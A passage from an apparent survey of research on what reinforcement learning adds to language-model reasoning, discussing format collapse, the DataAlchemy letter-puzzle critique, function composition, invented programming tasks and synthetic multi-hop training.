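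Theory suggests that the narrowing can happen even when no format is better than the others. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified model with several equally good strategies and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, GRPO eventually puts all the probability on a single good strategy, because whichever one is more common gets sampled and reinforced more often. A weak penalty may not prevent this. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, when the penalty is low and right answers earn equal rewards, the objective tends to favour concentrated output. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves diversity but somewhat lowers training accuracy, though Zhao and colleagues' test scores were barely lower with it.

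GRPO also converged on one format, but less smoothly. In one run the model seemed to be settling on prose, then switched to TinyGSM as its accuracy collapsed and then recovered. GRPO converged on TinyGSM even with $\beta$ at 0.01, perhaps because the software applies the penalty differently in the two algorithms.

Expert iteration produced only a mild shift towards one format after three rounds, and its accuracy lagged behind PPO's. For a model pretrained with eight copies of TinyGSM, accuracy stayed below 45%, compared with about 60% after PPO. In expert iteration, the model writes 64 answers to each question, and the researchers remove the wrong answers and the duplicates and fine-tune on the rest. They repeat the process with the improved model's answers, but always restart the fine-tuning from the original base model. Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences from PPO to these restarts.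 Removing duplicates may also contribute, since it reduces the weight of any solution that the model writes repeatedly.

### Transfer to harder problems

Zhao and colleagues also tested the 1-billion-parameter models on harder mathematics before and after RL on GSM8K. Each cell gives the two scores in that order, as percentages. MMQA is another question-and-answer dataset.

| Question-and-answer data | MATH-500, pass@1 | AIME 1983–2024, pass@1 | AIME 1983–2024, pass@64 |
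|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 → 9.6 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 4.7 → 7.1 |
| TinyGSM and 4 × OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6 → 12.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 → 43.6 | 2.5 → 6.5 | 26.4 → 37.4 |
| OpenMathInstruct2 and MMQA | 34.6 → 44.4 | 2.9 → 7.9 | 26.6 → 36.6 |
| All three main datasets | 33.4 → 43.8 | 2.5 → 7.2 | 25.1 → 38.2 |

Every model improved on MATH-500 with RL, and the largest gains went to models pretrained on OpenMathInstruct2, which includes synthetic problems modelled on MATH. The pretraining data mattered far more than RL here. Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to TinyGSM raised the score before RL by almost 29 points, while RL added about 10. On the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, no model's pass@1 rose by more than 2.2 points, which is two problems.

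The rise in AIME pass@64 could reflect expansion on problems much harder than those used for RL, but there are other possible explanations. Random guessing would solve about 6% of AIME problems within 64 tries, so a model that scores zero is probably failing to give usable answers. If RL taught the models to finish their answers properly, they would also make more correct guesses. Zhao and colleagues also warn that older AIME questions may overlap with MATH. The newer questions avoid that problem, and pass@64 on them rose by 4 to 19 points, but the paper reports inconsistent baselines. The base model trained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 scores 0% on these questions in one table and 10% in another.

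RL on MATH's own training questions raised MATH-500 pass@1 by 6 to 8 points in three models, less than RL on the easier GSM8K questions did, and changed pass@64 by no more than about 3 points. The comparison is rough because Zhao and colleagues did not retune the settings for MATH. Still, if RL had mainly taught new mathematics, the MATH questions should have helped more than the GSM8K questions.

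To see what had improved, they asked GPT-4.5 to classify the errors in MATH-500 answers that were wrong before RL and right afterwards. Most were misread questions or faulty logic, and fewer were arithmetic mistakes. They concluded that RL improved comprehension and reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the comparison leaves out answers that went from right to wrong, and a model that merely answers more reliably would also make fewer logical errors.

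### Is amplifying a style the same as amplifying an ability?

A model's accuracy is the sum, over formats, of how often it uses each format times how often that format gives the right answer. RL can raise the total by changing the first quantity alone. Suppose a model writes code 30% of the time and is right in half of those cases, and its prose is right 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 29%. If it switches entirely to code, its accuracy can rise to 50% without any improvement in either format. (Even this assumes that code works equally well on the questions the model used to answer in prose.)

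Switching between formats cannot explain all of Zhao and colleagues' results. They pretrained one small model on TinyGSM alone, so it had no other format to switch to, and RL still improved it. Its answers also became more uniform, down to the choice of quotation marks, so some of the improvement may have come from following TinyGSM's conventions more closely. In small models trained on the general documents and different amounts of TinyGSM, RL sharpened performance within a single format, raising majority-vote accuracy by 5 to 10 points without raising pass@64.

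The marker identifies the source of an answer's format, but the skill behind the answer may have come from elsewhere in the mixture. At 1 billion parameters, the model pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 did better on GSM8K after RL than models trained on TinyGSM alone or on OpenMathInstruct2 and MMQA. TinyGSM seems to have helped even though the model answered in prose and no longer wrote anything resembling TinyGSM, but the mixtures also differed in other ways.

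Sometimes, though, a model can solve a problem only when it answers in a particular style. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compute the parity of 50 bits, which is their product when each bit is written as +1 or −1. A quarter of the pretraining examples showed the running product after every bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The model learned the long method but could only guess when it answered briefly. When sampled, it used the long method a quarter of the time, so it was right 25% + 75%/2 = 62.5% of the time.

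With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the model did no better than chance. The first token of a long answer is the first bit, which a short guess matches half the time. If a share $p$ of answers are long, the chance that an answer continues after a matching first token is $2p/(1+p)$, which exceeds one half only when $p$ is above one third. At 25%, the model therefore stops after one token. Long answers are always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so one round of keeping only correct answers doubles the odds of long answers and raises their share from 25% to 40%. Greedy accuracy then jumps to 100%. In the transformer experiments, RL produced this jump after only a handful of training sequences.

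The model gained a great deal in practice, but it had learned the method in pretraining. When the researchers tried seven-digit multiplication with only 10% long examples, the model never learned the long method, so RL had nothing to amplify. Zhao and colleagues also measured pass@1 with greedy decoding, so some of their gains could reflect the same kind of tipping point. In a more realistic test, Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K solutions, only 5% of which showed their reasoning. With RL, it quickly matched the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on full solutions, then surpassed it with answers that no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the later gains drew on Llama's original pretraining, which they could not inspect.

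### Later tests and the case for training from scratch

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) give evidence in *Select and Improve* that RL need not settle on one strategy. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic modulo 11 with renamed numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. SFT taught the model to work either forwards through the operations or backwards from the end, and at first it chose between these strategies at random. RL on longer problems raised its accuracy from 47.0% to 95.7%, as it learned to work forwards on the first kind of problem and backwards on the second. When 90% of the RL problems suited the forward strategy, about 90% of the answers used it.

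This result is compatible with *Echo Chamber*, because GSM8K questions are all much alike and a model may have little to gain from keeping several formats. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also separated getting better at a strategy from choosing between strategies. RL raised the accuracy of a model that knew only the backward strategy from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems suited to that strategy, but left it at about 12% on the others. The improvement required RL problems longer than those in SFT. RL on short problems slightly lowered the accuracy of the single-strategy models.

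Zhao and colleagues use their study to argue for pretraining small models from scratch, because undisclosed pretraining data can lead to spurious conclusions about what RL does. Later work supports this concern. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards and got different outcomes. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that the success of early RL depends more on the composition of the pretraining data than on model size.

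But *Echo Chamber* also shows how a small proxy can mislead. Models of both sizes converged on a single format, but the larger models, with less than seven times as many parameters, converged on a different one from the small models. Someone who had trained only the small models would have predicted the wrong format for the larger ones.

The choice of questions also limits the conclusion. All three main datasets include problems generated from GSM8K's training questions, which the main runs also used for RL, so the models began RL with plenty of relevant solutions to amplify. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) treats amplification as what RL does when a model can already produce complete solutions, and expects RL to behave differently when the model has only the component skills. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports such a case in an artificial symbol-rewriting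 task with known pretraining data. After RL, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more samples. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers helped at first and then stalled, much as expert iteration fell behind PPO in *Echo Chamber*.

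## Letter puzzles and the claim that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage

The small model that Ye and colleagues trained could solve problems longer than any in its training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University gave small models a much simpler task, but these models were perfect only on familiar kinds of problem and failed almost completely on slightly different ones. The researchers concluded that the reasoning traces of language models in general are a "brittle mirage". The failures are real and informative, but the experiments support only a much narrower claim.

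### How DataAlchemy works

The testbed, DataAlchemy, consists of strings of letters and operations on them. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. A query gives a string and the operations to apply, in order. For the string APPL with F1 and then F2, a complete example looks like this:

| Part | Text | How it arises |
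|---|---|---|
| Query | A P P L, F1, F2 | – |
| Trace | N C C Y, F2 | F1 turns A into N, P into C and L into Y; F2 remains |
| Answer | C C Y N | F2 moves the N to the end |

A program can generate all 456,976 four-letter strings and check every step. The models train only on such examples, using next-token prediction. The smallest GPT-style model has 4 layers, 4 attention heads and hidden states of 32 numbers, for a total of about 68,000 parameters. The latest version of the paper covers twelve models trained from scratch, in two architectures, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. It also includes two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the letter task.

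### New combinations of operations

With two operations there are only four two-step combinations. The researchers trained on some of them and tested on another, scoring the reasoning trace and the answer separately.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Trace right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
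| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the F2 F2 test, the model carried out the first F2 correctly but got the second step wrong. During training, F1 had always followed an initial F2, and the model apparently learned the pair as a unit. Even the 0.01% score is accidental, because F1 and F2 give the same result for some strings. Both turn ANAN into NANA, for example, so a model that applies the wrong operation still gets the right answer. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976, or 0.006%, so a model that always applied the wrong second operation would score about what these models scored.

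In the last two tests, the answers were right but the traces were wrong. F1 changes the letters and F2 moves them, so applying them in either order gives the same result. A model trained only on F1 F2 wrote the F1 F2 trace whatever the query asked for. Given HUSP with F1 twice, one such model correctly wrote UHFC and then wrote F2 where the query had F1. Its training queries had all contained the same two labels in the same order, so it could produce the right trace in training without using them. When the researchers added a third operation, for which order does matter, accuracy on swapped pairs fell to zero for both traces and answers.

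The paper also reports 0% for models that had seen only F1 and then had to apply F2. This result is not evidence about reasoning, because the training data contained no information about what F2 does and a person would have scored zero too.

New letters caused failures as well. A model trained on strings from A to M had to apply F2 and then F1 to NNNQ. Its first step should have been NNQN, but it wrote AACE, a string that uses only letters from A to M. Its answer, NNPR, is what F1 correctly gives for AACE, so only the first step was wrong. *To See the Unseen* (2026) offers a partial explanation for such failures: during training, the internal representations of unused symbols collapse to nearly the same vector, so the network can hardly distinguish them. This cannot be the full explanation here, because F1 turns A to M into N to Z, so the model had already seen the "new" letters as outputs.

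### New lengths and formats

Models trained only on four-letter strings got 0% of strings with two, three, five or six letters entirely right. They tended to output four letters anyway. For example, applying F1 and F2 to IGLLQ should give TYYDV, but the model wrote TYYV. Packing the training text differently, so that training included more varied lengths, improved the scores.

The number of steps mattered in the same way. Models trained only on two-step problems failed on one-step and three-step problems, and the fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B did no better, with a best score of 0.26%. This need not contradict Ye and colleagues, because their model had trained on every length up to 15 operations, whereas these had trained on only one. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports a similar collapse in models trained on one narrow band of problems, which fell from 99.8% to 0% when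 the depth of the structure changed. Those models wrote no traces, and adding traces almost always improved generalisation.

For the format tests, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the query. With 5% noise, exact accuracy fell from 100% to 32.3% for the fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and to 10.0% for Qwen3-14B. With 30% noise, both scored about 1% or below. Insertions lowered accuracy the most, and noise in the letters or operations lowered it more than noise elsewhere. Some edits also changed the problem itself. In the paper's example of a deletion, the query loses one of its two operations and becomes a one-step problem, which the model had never seen, so the example tests length as much as format.

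### What a little fine-tuning repairs

Zhao, Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a small share of the missing data. For new combinations of operations, a share of 0.015% was generally enough for accuracy to recover quickly. If that is a share of all four-letter strings, it is about 70 examples. For new strings of letters, fine-tuning worked well only when the examples were close to the test strings. The paper describes no such fine-tuning for new lengths or formats.

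The researchers call fine-tuning a patch that slightly enlarges the range of familiar problems without giving the model any abstract ability. But the model could not have memorized the answers for hundreds of thousands of strings from 70 examples. After seeing a few cases of F2 F2, it could apply F2 twice to strings it had not seen in that combination. More likely, the model could already perform each operation, and the examples corrected which one it performed next.

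### The general conclusion and the evidence for it

Zhao, Tan and colleagues conclude in their appendix that chain of thought is sophisticated pattern matching, limited by the training data, rather than a mechanism for genuine logical inference. They say this extends to large pretrained models, though they list the artificial setting among the study's limitations. The paper appeared in July 2026 in the *Findings of ACL 2026*, a computational linguistics venue.

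They support the conclusion with a theorem. Let $R_{\text{test}}$ be the expected error on the test, $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ the error on $n$ training examples, $B$ the largest possible error, and $\Delta$ the distance between the training and test distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

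This inequality gives an upper bound on the error and does not predict that the error will be high. When the test contains only combinations that never occur in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible error. The inequality then holds for every model, including one that generalises perfectly. Under another theorem in the appendix, the chance of success falls exponentially as problems become more novel, but the proof assumes that each novelty multiplies that chance by a factor below one.

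So the case depends on the experiments, and an earlier study with a very similar task had different results. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, also used substitutions and reorderings of short strings, the same families as F1 and F2. They had 20 operations, plus one that does nothing, and chained five at a time. Even with each operation kept to its usual place in the chain, this gave 3,125 combinations. Transformers trained on a small part of these generalised to the many they had not seen, and generalised better when they wrote out intermediate results. They failed on some combinations when the training data always presented operations in the same order. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that transformers trained with traces generalise on tasks that combine operations.

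*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile these results. They trained small transformers on six string functions and varied how much the positions and neighbouring pairs of functions differed between training and test. Accuracy fell steadily as the difference grew, even for models that wrote out their steps. A new combination in a longer chain can consist entirely of familiar pairs, but in a chain of two it is always a new pair, so DataAlchemy's main test is at the hardest end of that scale. Pruthi and colleagues also found that models trained to answer without steps did well mainly where a test combination computed the same function as one seen in training, which is how DataAlchemy's models got 100% of the swapped pairs right.

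Zhao, Tan and colleagues found that transformers trained on one to three combinations of two operations learn those combinations rather than a general rule for chaining operations. This finding is well supported and held across a wide range of model sizes, but it does not follow that a model trained on trillions of varied tokens has the same limitation.

The tests on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B were meant to close this gap. The models scored 8.5% and 0.01% on new combinations. But the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples, all in a private notation that the models had at first answered at random. The results show how narrowly a model generalises from that kind of training, not how it would do if asked in English to shift some letters twice.

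The paper's example from an ordinary chatbot is even weaker evidence. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, a Gemini model reasoned correctly that 1776 was a leap year and then called it a normal year. The Decoder's reporter tried the question on GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both got it right.

### Goedecke's objections

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Sean Goedecke likes the idea of training a toy model on something like reasoning but rejects the paper's conclusion. His main objection is that the task is computation. Every query has one prescribed path, so the model never has to choose between approaches, notice a mistake or turn back. Reasoning models constantly do these things, in phrases such as "wait, what if we tried", and Goedecke thinks they need human language to do them. He also considers a model of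 about 600,000 parameters too small to support conclusions about models thousands of times larger, since developers could not build working reasoning models until the underlying models were good enough. Finally, he notes that the paper has no human baseline. People also rely on templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and do badly outside their field, so these failures cannot show that a model's reasoning is fake.

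The best reply to the first objection is that all reasoning involves carrying out known steps in a new order. A model that cannot apply F2 twice is unlikely to succeed at a search where it must also decide *when* to apply F2. Right answers with wrong traces matter here too, because they show that a trace can misdescribe the requested procedure even when the task is unambiguous. By this argument, the task tests something reasoning needs, but testing backtracking would still require a search problem, such as a maze with dead ends. That problem could use symbols instead of English, which would also test Goedecke's claim about language.

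The objection that the models were too small is now much weaker, because models trained from scratch with up to 3 billion parameters failed in much the same way. But those models trained on the same letter strings, and adding parameters does not create a training signal to use labels that never vary. The objection that the training data lacks variety still stands, and it is close to the one Davis made about iGSM. Adding more operations and longer chains to DataAlchemy might answer it, but training a still larger model on the existing data would not.

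A larger model or a search task would not supply the human baseline. The narrow findings don't need one, because a program can establish that a step is wrong regardless of how often people make the same mistake. But calling language models' reasoning a mirage implies a comparison with real reasoning, so that claim needs a human baseline or at least a definition. A human trial would be easy to run by showing people worked examples of three combinations and asking for the fourth. Most people would probably manage it, which would strengthen the paper's case that these models learn differently from people.

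### What the study says about training stages

The experiments separate training data from test data but have no RL stage. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about what pretraining and RL each contribute to reasoning, by showing what a model may lack when RL begins.

DataAlchemy would be a poor starting point for RL that rewards only the final answer. On F2 F2, the model's rare successes come from strings like ANAN, where the wrong operation happens to give the right result, so rewarding them would reinforce the mistake. On swapped pairs, every answer would earn the full reward, so nothing would correct the trace. It is also unclear how close the model was to producing the right steps, because the main scores come from nearly deterministic decoding and the paper doesn't report pass@k. A model that would take the correct second step in 5% of samples could look the same in these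 tables as one that would never take it, but RL could quickly make that step more frequent in the first model.

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), by contrast, transformers rewarded for final answers on a chain-following task solved every test problem, including ones more complex than any in training. This happens only with the right data, as the paper's full title states. Both the task and the training method differ from DataAlchemy's, so the comparison cannot show that RL made the difference.

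## New tasks for existing models: composed string functions and invented programs

Most of DataAlchemy's models trained only on letter puzzles, so they had no general skills to use when tested. Many studies of RL instead start with an existing language model that can already write fluent reasoning traces, and give it an invented task that its pretraining data cannot have covered. This takes far less compute than pretraining and lets researchers work with models of several billion parameters, but they cannot remove the general skills the model already has.

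### Rewarding compositions of known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RL could teach a model to combine skills it had learned separately. They wrote 25 short Python functions that change a string, for instance by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained.

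Yuan and colleagues first used rejection fine-tuning to teach the model what each function does. They showed it a function's code and an input, sampled ten answers and kept the correct ones. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to work out the output from the function's name and the input.

Yuan and colleagues then used RL to train the model on problems that nest one function inside another. The code was still hidden, and the model was rewarded only for producing the right final string. They divided the functions into two groups, using compositions from one group for RL and compositions from the other for testing. The model therefore knew every function in the test but had not practised combining them during RL.

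One test problem asks for func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))), which Python evaluates from the inside out.

| Function | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| func_2 | removes vowels | htk |
| func_14 | doubles every letter | hhttkk |
| func_10 | alternates lower and upper case | hHtTkK |

Before RL, the model applied only one function, confused func_14 with func_10 and answered hToEk. After RL on single functions, it skipped func_14 and answered hTk. After RL on pairs, it first doubled the letters of the original string, including the vowels, then identified how the calls were nested, started again and gave the right answer.

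After RL on single functions, the model's accuracy was about 90% on single functions, below 25% on pairs, and near zero on longer chains. After RL on pairs, accuracy was 64% on new pairs and 27% on chains of three, which did not occur in RL. A model trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs did about as well. On chains of four, accuracy rose from 1% to about 15%.

Accuracy falls faster with depth than it would if each function had the same independent chance of error. In that case, 64% accuracy on pairs would imply 80% per function and about 51% on chains of three. However, longer chains produce longer and odder strings, which may make each step harder.

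The types of mistakes also changed after RL. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the answers to chains of three functions. Before RL, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, and over a third misread it. After RL on chains of two, no answer ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

RL also raised pass@k at large k. On chains of five, the gap between the model trained on the mixture and the model before RL grew from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 points at k = 1,024. On single functions and pairs, which the model could already solve before RL given enough attempts, the gap shrank as k grew. RL therefore expanded what the model could do on the hard problems and sharpened existing abilities on the easy ones, which is directly relevant to the dispute with Yue and colleagues.

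It is less clear that the model learned composition in a broad sense, because a chain of four differs from a chain of two mainly in length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse generalising to longer problems with generalising to new compositions. They studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and sorted the model's solutions by the shape of the expression. What the model learned through RL carried over to shapes that were absent from training. But some shapes remained much harder than others at the same depth, so the number of steps alone does not describe what a model has learned to combine.

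### Whether RL was necessary

Yuan and colleagues also ran several rounds of rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs, training the model on its own correct answers. The model reached only 15% on new pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three. They concluded that RL is a key ingredient. The results support this when RL is compared with rejection fine-tuning, which resembles the expert iteration that lagged behind PPO in *Echo Chamber*. They do not show that supervised training in general fails, because the model had few correct answers of its own to learn from.

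Supervised training plays a larger role in other work with string functions. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), SFT on compositions brought a model to about 40% on chains of four before any RL, and RL then raised this to about 50%. RL without that SFT stayed below 3%, even with twice as many training tokens. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused Yuan and colleagues' functions and began with SFT on worked chains of three. The resulting model solved 4.8% of new chains of four. RL on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount of RL on chains of three instead raised it to 42.6%.

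A result from Krishnamurthy and colleagues conflicts more directly with that of Yuan and colleagues. Krishnamurthy's team used their renamed arithmetic to link several small problems so that each answer fed into the next. RL improved performance on chains of three to five problems if SFT had included chains of two. When SFT had included only separate problems, RL on the longer chains did not help, even though the model could solve each problem on its own.

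These results may differ because the models succeeded by chance at different rates. Yuan and colleagues applied RL to pairs, which their model sometimes solved from the start, so there were correct answers to reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of three or more, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* began with chains of four. RL on pairs in the renamed arithmetic would test this explanation. The models also differed in size, and the string problems presented composition as nested Python calls, a notation that Llama already handled well.

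Studies agree more on what models need to practise during RL. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on those skills but mostly failed when a problem required two together. Yuan and colleagues suggest they failed because the training never rewarded combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills more reliably than practice on separate skills improved performance on combined tasks.

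### Transfer to a number game

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether practice with strings would help models in Countdown. A three-number problem might be to make 99 from 95, 14 and 18, and one solution is 95 − 14 + 18. None of the models had been trained on Countdown with RL, but some had learned its basic skills through rejection fine-tuning.

| Preparation for Countdown | RL on strings | Accuracy with three numbers |
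|---|---|---|
| None | single functions and pairs | fails completely |
| Basic skills | none | about 17% |
| Basic skills | single functions | about 20% |
| Basic skills | single functions and pairs | 35% |

On problems with four numbers, the last of these models solved about 6%, and the others solved almost none. RL on single functions barely helped, so the gain depended on what the model practiced during RL.

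What transferred is harder to identify. Yuan and colleagues call it a compositional meta-skill, but Countdown requires searching for an expression, whereas the string problems prescribe every step. Before RL, the model most often failed on string problems by stopping after one function. RL on pairs of functions may have taught it to keep working until it had used everything in the problem, which would also help in Countdown.

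### Inventing a programming language

Yuan and colleagues relied on their model's occasional successes to start RL, whereas Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose a problem on which their model initially had no successes. Their benchmark, DELTA, consists of families of generated programming problems. Its most unusual tasks are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each robot carries. Sun and colleagues turned the factories into programs in a small language they designed. One kind of instruction removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot along a path that depends on that colour, and the other adds a colour at the back.

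The puzzles come in 14 families. The main experiment used a family called HAS, in which the program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. It had 742 training problems and 100 test problems. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, received a description of the language in the prompt but solved none of the problems in 128 tries each. On 100 problems, that would amount to 12,800 failures, which would put its average success rate below about 0.02%.

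RL made no progress when only fully correct programs earned a reward. The rewards were all equal, as in a GRPO group of eight wrong answers, so they gave no direction for improvement. Sun and colleagues therefore began with a *warm-up* that gave partial credit. They ran each program on several test tapes and based the reward on the fraction it handled correctly.

Partial credit alone stopped helping after about 100 training steps, when almost no programs were fully correct. It is an imperfect guide because a program that rejects every tape still gets credit for the ones it should reject. But it had trained the model enough that it occasionally produced complete solutions. Sun and colleagues then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Accuracy then rose sharply, and the final model solved essentially the whole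 family.

### Why the score stays flat and then jumps

Sun and colleagues call the jump *grokking*, a word first used for small networks that memorised their training examples and, much later, suddenly began to solve new ones. Here the model was failing on the training problems too before the jump, so the two cases are alike mainly in the shape of the learning curve.

Gradual learning can produce a sudden rise in the success rate. Each training step used 768 answers, 16 for each of 48 problems. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one of these is a correct program on average. Each success makes the next one slightly more likely, so learning speeds up as successes become more common.

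A simple model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ sets the success rate $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and training moves $\theta$ in the direction that most increases the expected reward. The slope of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. It sets the speed at which $\theta$ moves, and it also converts that movement into a change in $p$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2.$$

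If $p$ starts at 0.1%, about 89% of the time needed to reach 50% passes before $p$ reaches 1%. A graph of $p$ would look flat for a long time and then jump, even though the same process was at work throughout. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the details, and a real model has many parameters. Sun and colleagues may therefore still be right that their model found a key strategy at one moment, but the accuracy curve alone is not enough to establish this.

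Putting earlier successful answers back into training made the jump come sooner but slowed the final improvement. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also made the jump come sooner, though training became less stable.

Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles were of the right kind. After some basic families, the model practised one of two others of similar difficulty before moving on to HAS. It achieved nearly complete success after practising matching colour patterns, but not after practising reading the colours as binary numbers and comparing them with a threshold. The warm-up failed on a harder family called PREPEND, where the program must put colours at the front of the tape. Partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a correct program.

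### Generalisation to new simulations

Sun and colleagues tested generalisation with BouncingSim, in which the model writes a program that predicts where bouncing objects will be at a given time. They trained on 6,000 easy problems from six families, each with one complication, such as a rotating container or gravity. The model could already solve some of these, so it needed no warm-up. The share of fully correct programs still jumped to about 70% near step 200.

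| Test | Result after RL |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | below 10% |
| Two complications together | 60–70%, from near zero |
| Special starting states with exactly repeating motion | near zero |

The success with combined complications contrasts with the failures in *OMEGA* and with Yuan and colleagues' result for single functions. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine than mathematical methods, because one program can include both code for gravity and code for a moving wall. Combining two methods in mathematics often requires a new idea about how to use them together.

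They included the repeating motions to test *transformative* generalisation, meaning problems that call for a qualitatively different approach. The failure is clear, but its cause is uncertain. An accurate general simulator should also handle these cases, so small simulation errors could contribute to the failure along with a missing insight.

### From fictional families to real questions

If RL on an invented task teaches something general, it should help on ordinary benchmarks. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that require several linked facts. One of its generators, PhantomWiki, produces 25 fictional people with hobbies, friends and relatives, and generates a short article about each. A question might be "Who is the nephew of the birdwatcher's friend?" The prompt contains all 25 articles, so the model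 doesn't need to rely on memorized facts.

Kabra and colleagues gave small models RL on 10,000 such questions and tested them on five sets of multi-hop questions, most of them based on Wikipedia, again with the relevant text in the prompt. They scored answers by F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, F1 rose by 56% to 131% of its starting value, depending on the benchmark. RL on invented arithmetic stories or logic puzzles also helped. Training on real multi-hop questions still worked better.

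Some of this gain could come from putting the answer between the required tags. As a control, Kabra and colleagues ran RL that rewarded only the tags. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on HotpotQA, one of the real benchmarks, from 0.02 to 0.43, so its low starting score was largely due to formatting. They conclude that for the Qwen3 models, which already used the tags, all of the improvement came from learning to combine facts. Their HotpotQA scores do not quite support this conclusion. GSM-∞ here generates arithmetic stories.

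| Model | Before training | RL for tags only | SFT on GSM-∞ | RL on GSM-∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Rewarding tags explains little of the gain from RL for the smaller model but could explain most of it for the larger one. The larger model's share is uncertain because each of these scores has a standard error of about 0.02. SFT on worked solutions made both models far better at the invented arithmetic but helped much less on HotpotQA.

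The traces provide better evidence that the reasoning improved. On two benchmarks that supply the intermediate answers, Qwen3-0.6B's traces contained more of those answers as RL went on. But F1 scores only one answer per question, so these results cannot separate sharpening from expansion.

### Deeper proofs and richer logic

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which features of an invented task make it useful. Each problem from its generator, ScaleLogic, lists facts and rules about invented properties, followed by four conclusions, only one of which follows from them. A simple problem might state that Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, that anyone with both properties is a mammal, and that no mammal is a bird. The provable conclusion is that Alice is not a bird.

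To prevent shortcuts, the program builds a full proof for every option and then breaks three of them by removing or reversing one statement in each. Wang and colleagues could vary the depth of the proof separately from the *expressiveness* of the logic, or the kinds of rule it allows. The simplest of the five settings has only "if–then" rules, and the others add "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn.

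They trained Qwen3-4B with RL and counted the training steps $T$ needed to reach 90% accuracy on problems up to depth $D$. In every setting, the results closely fitted a power law,

$$T \propto D^{\gamma}.$$

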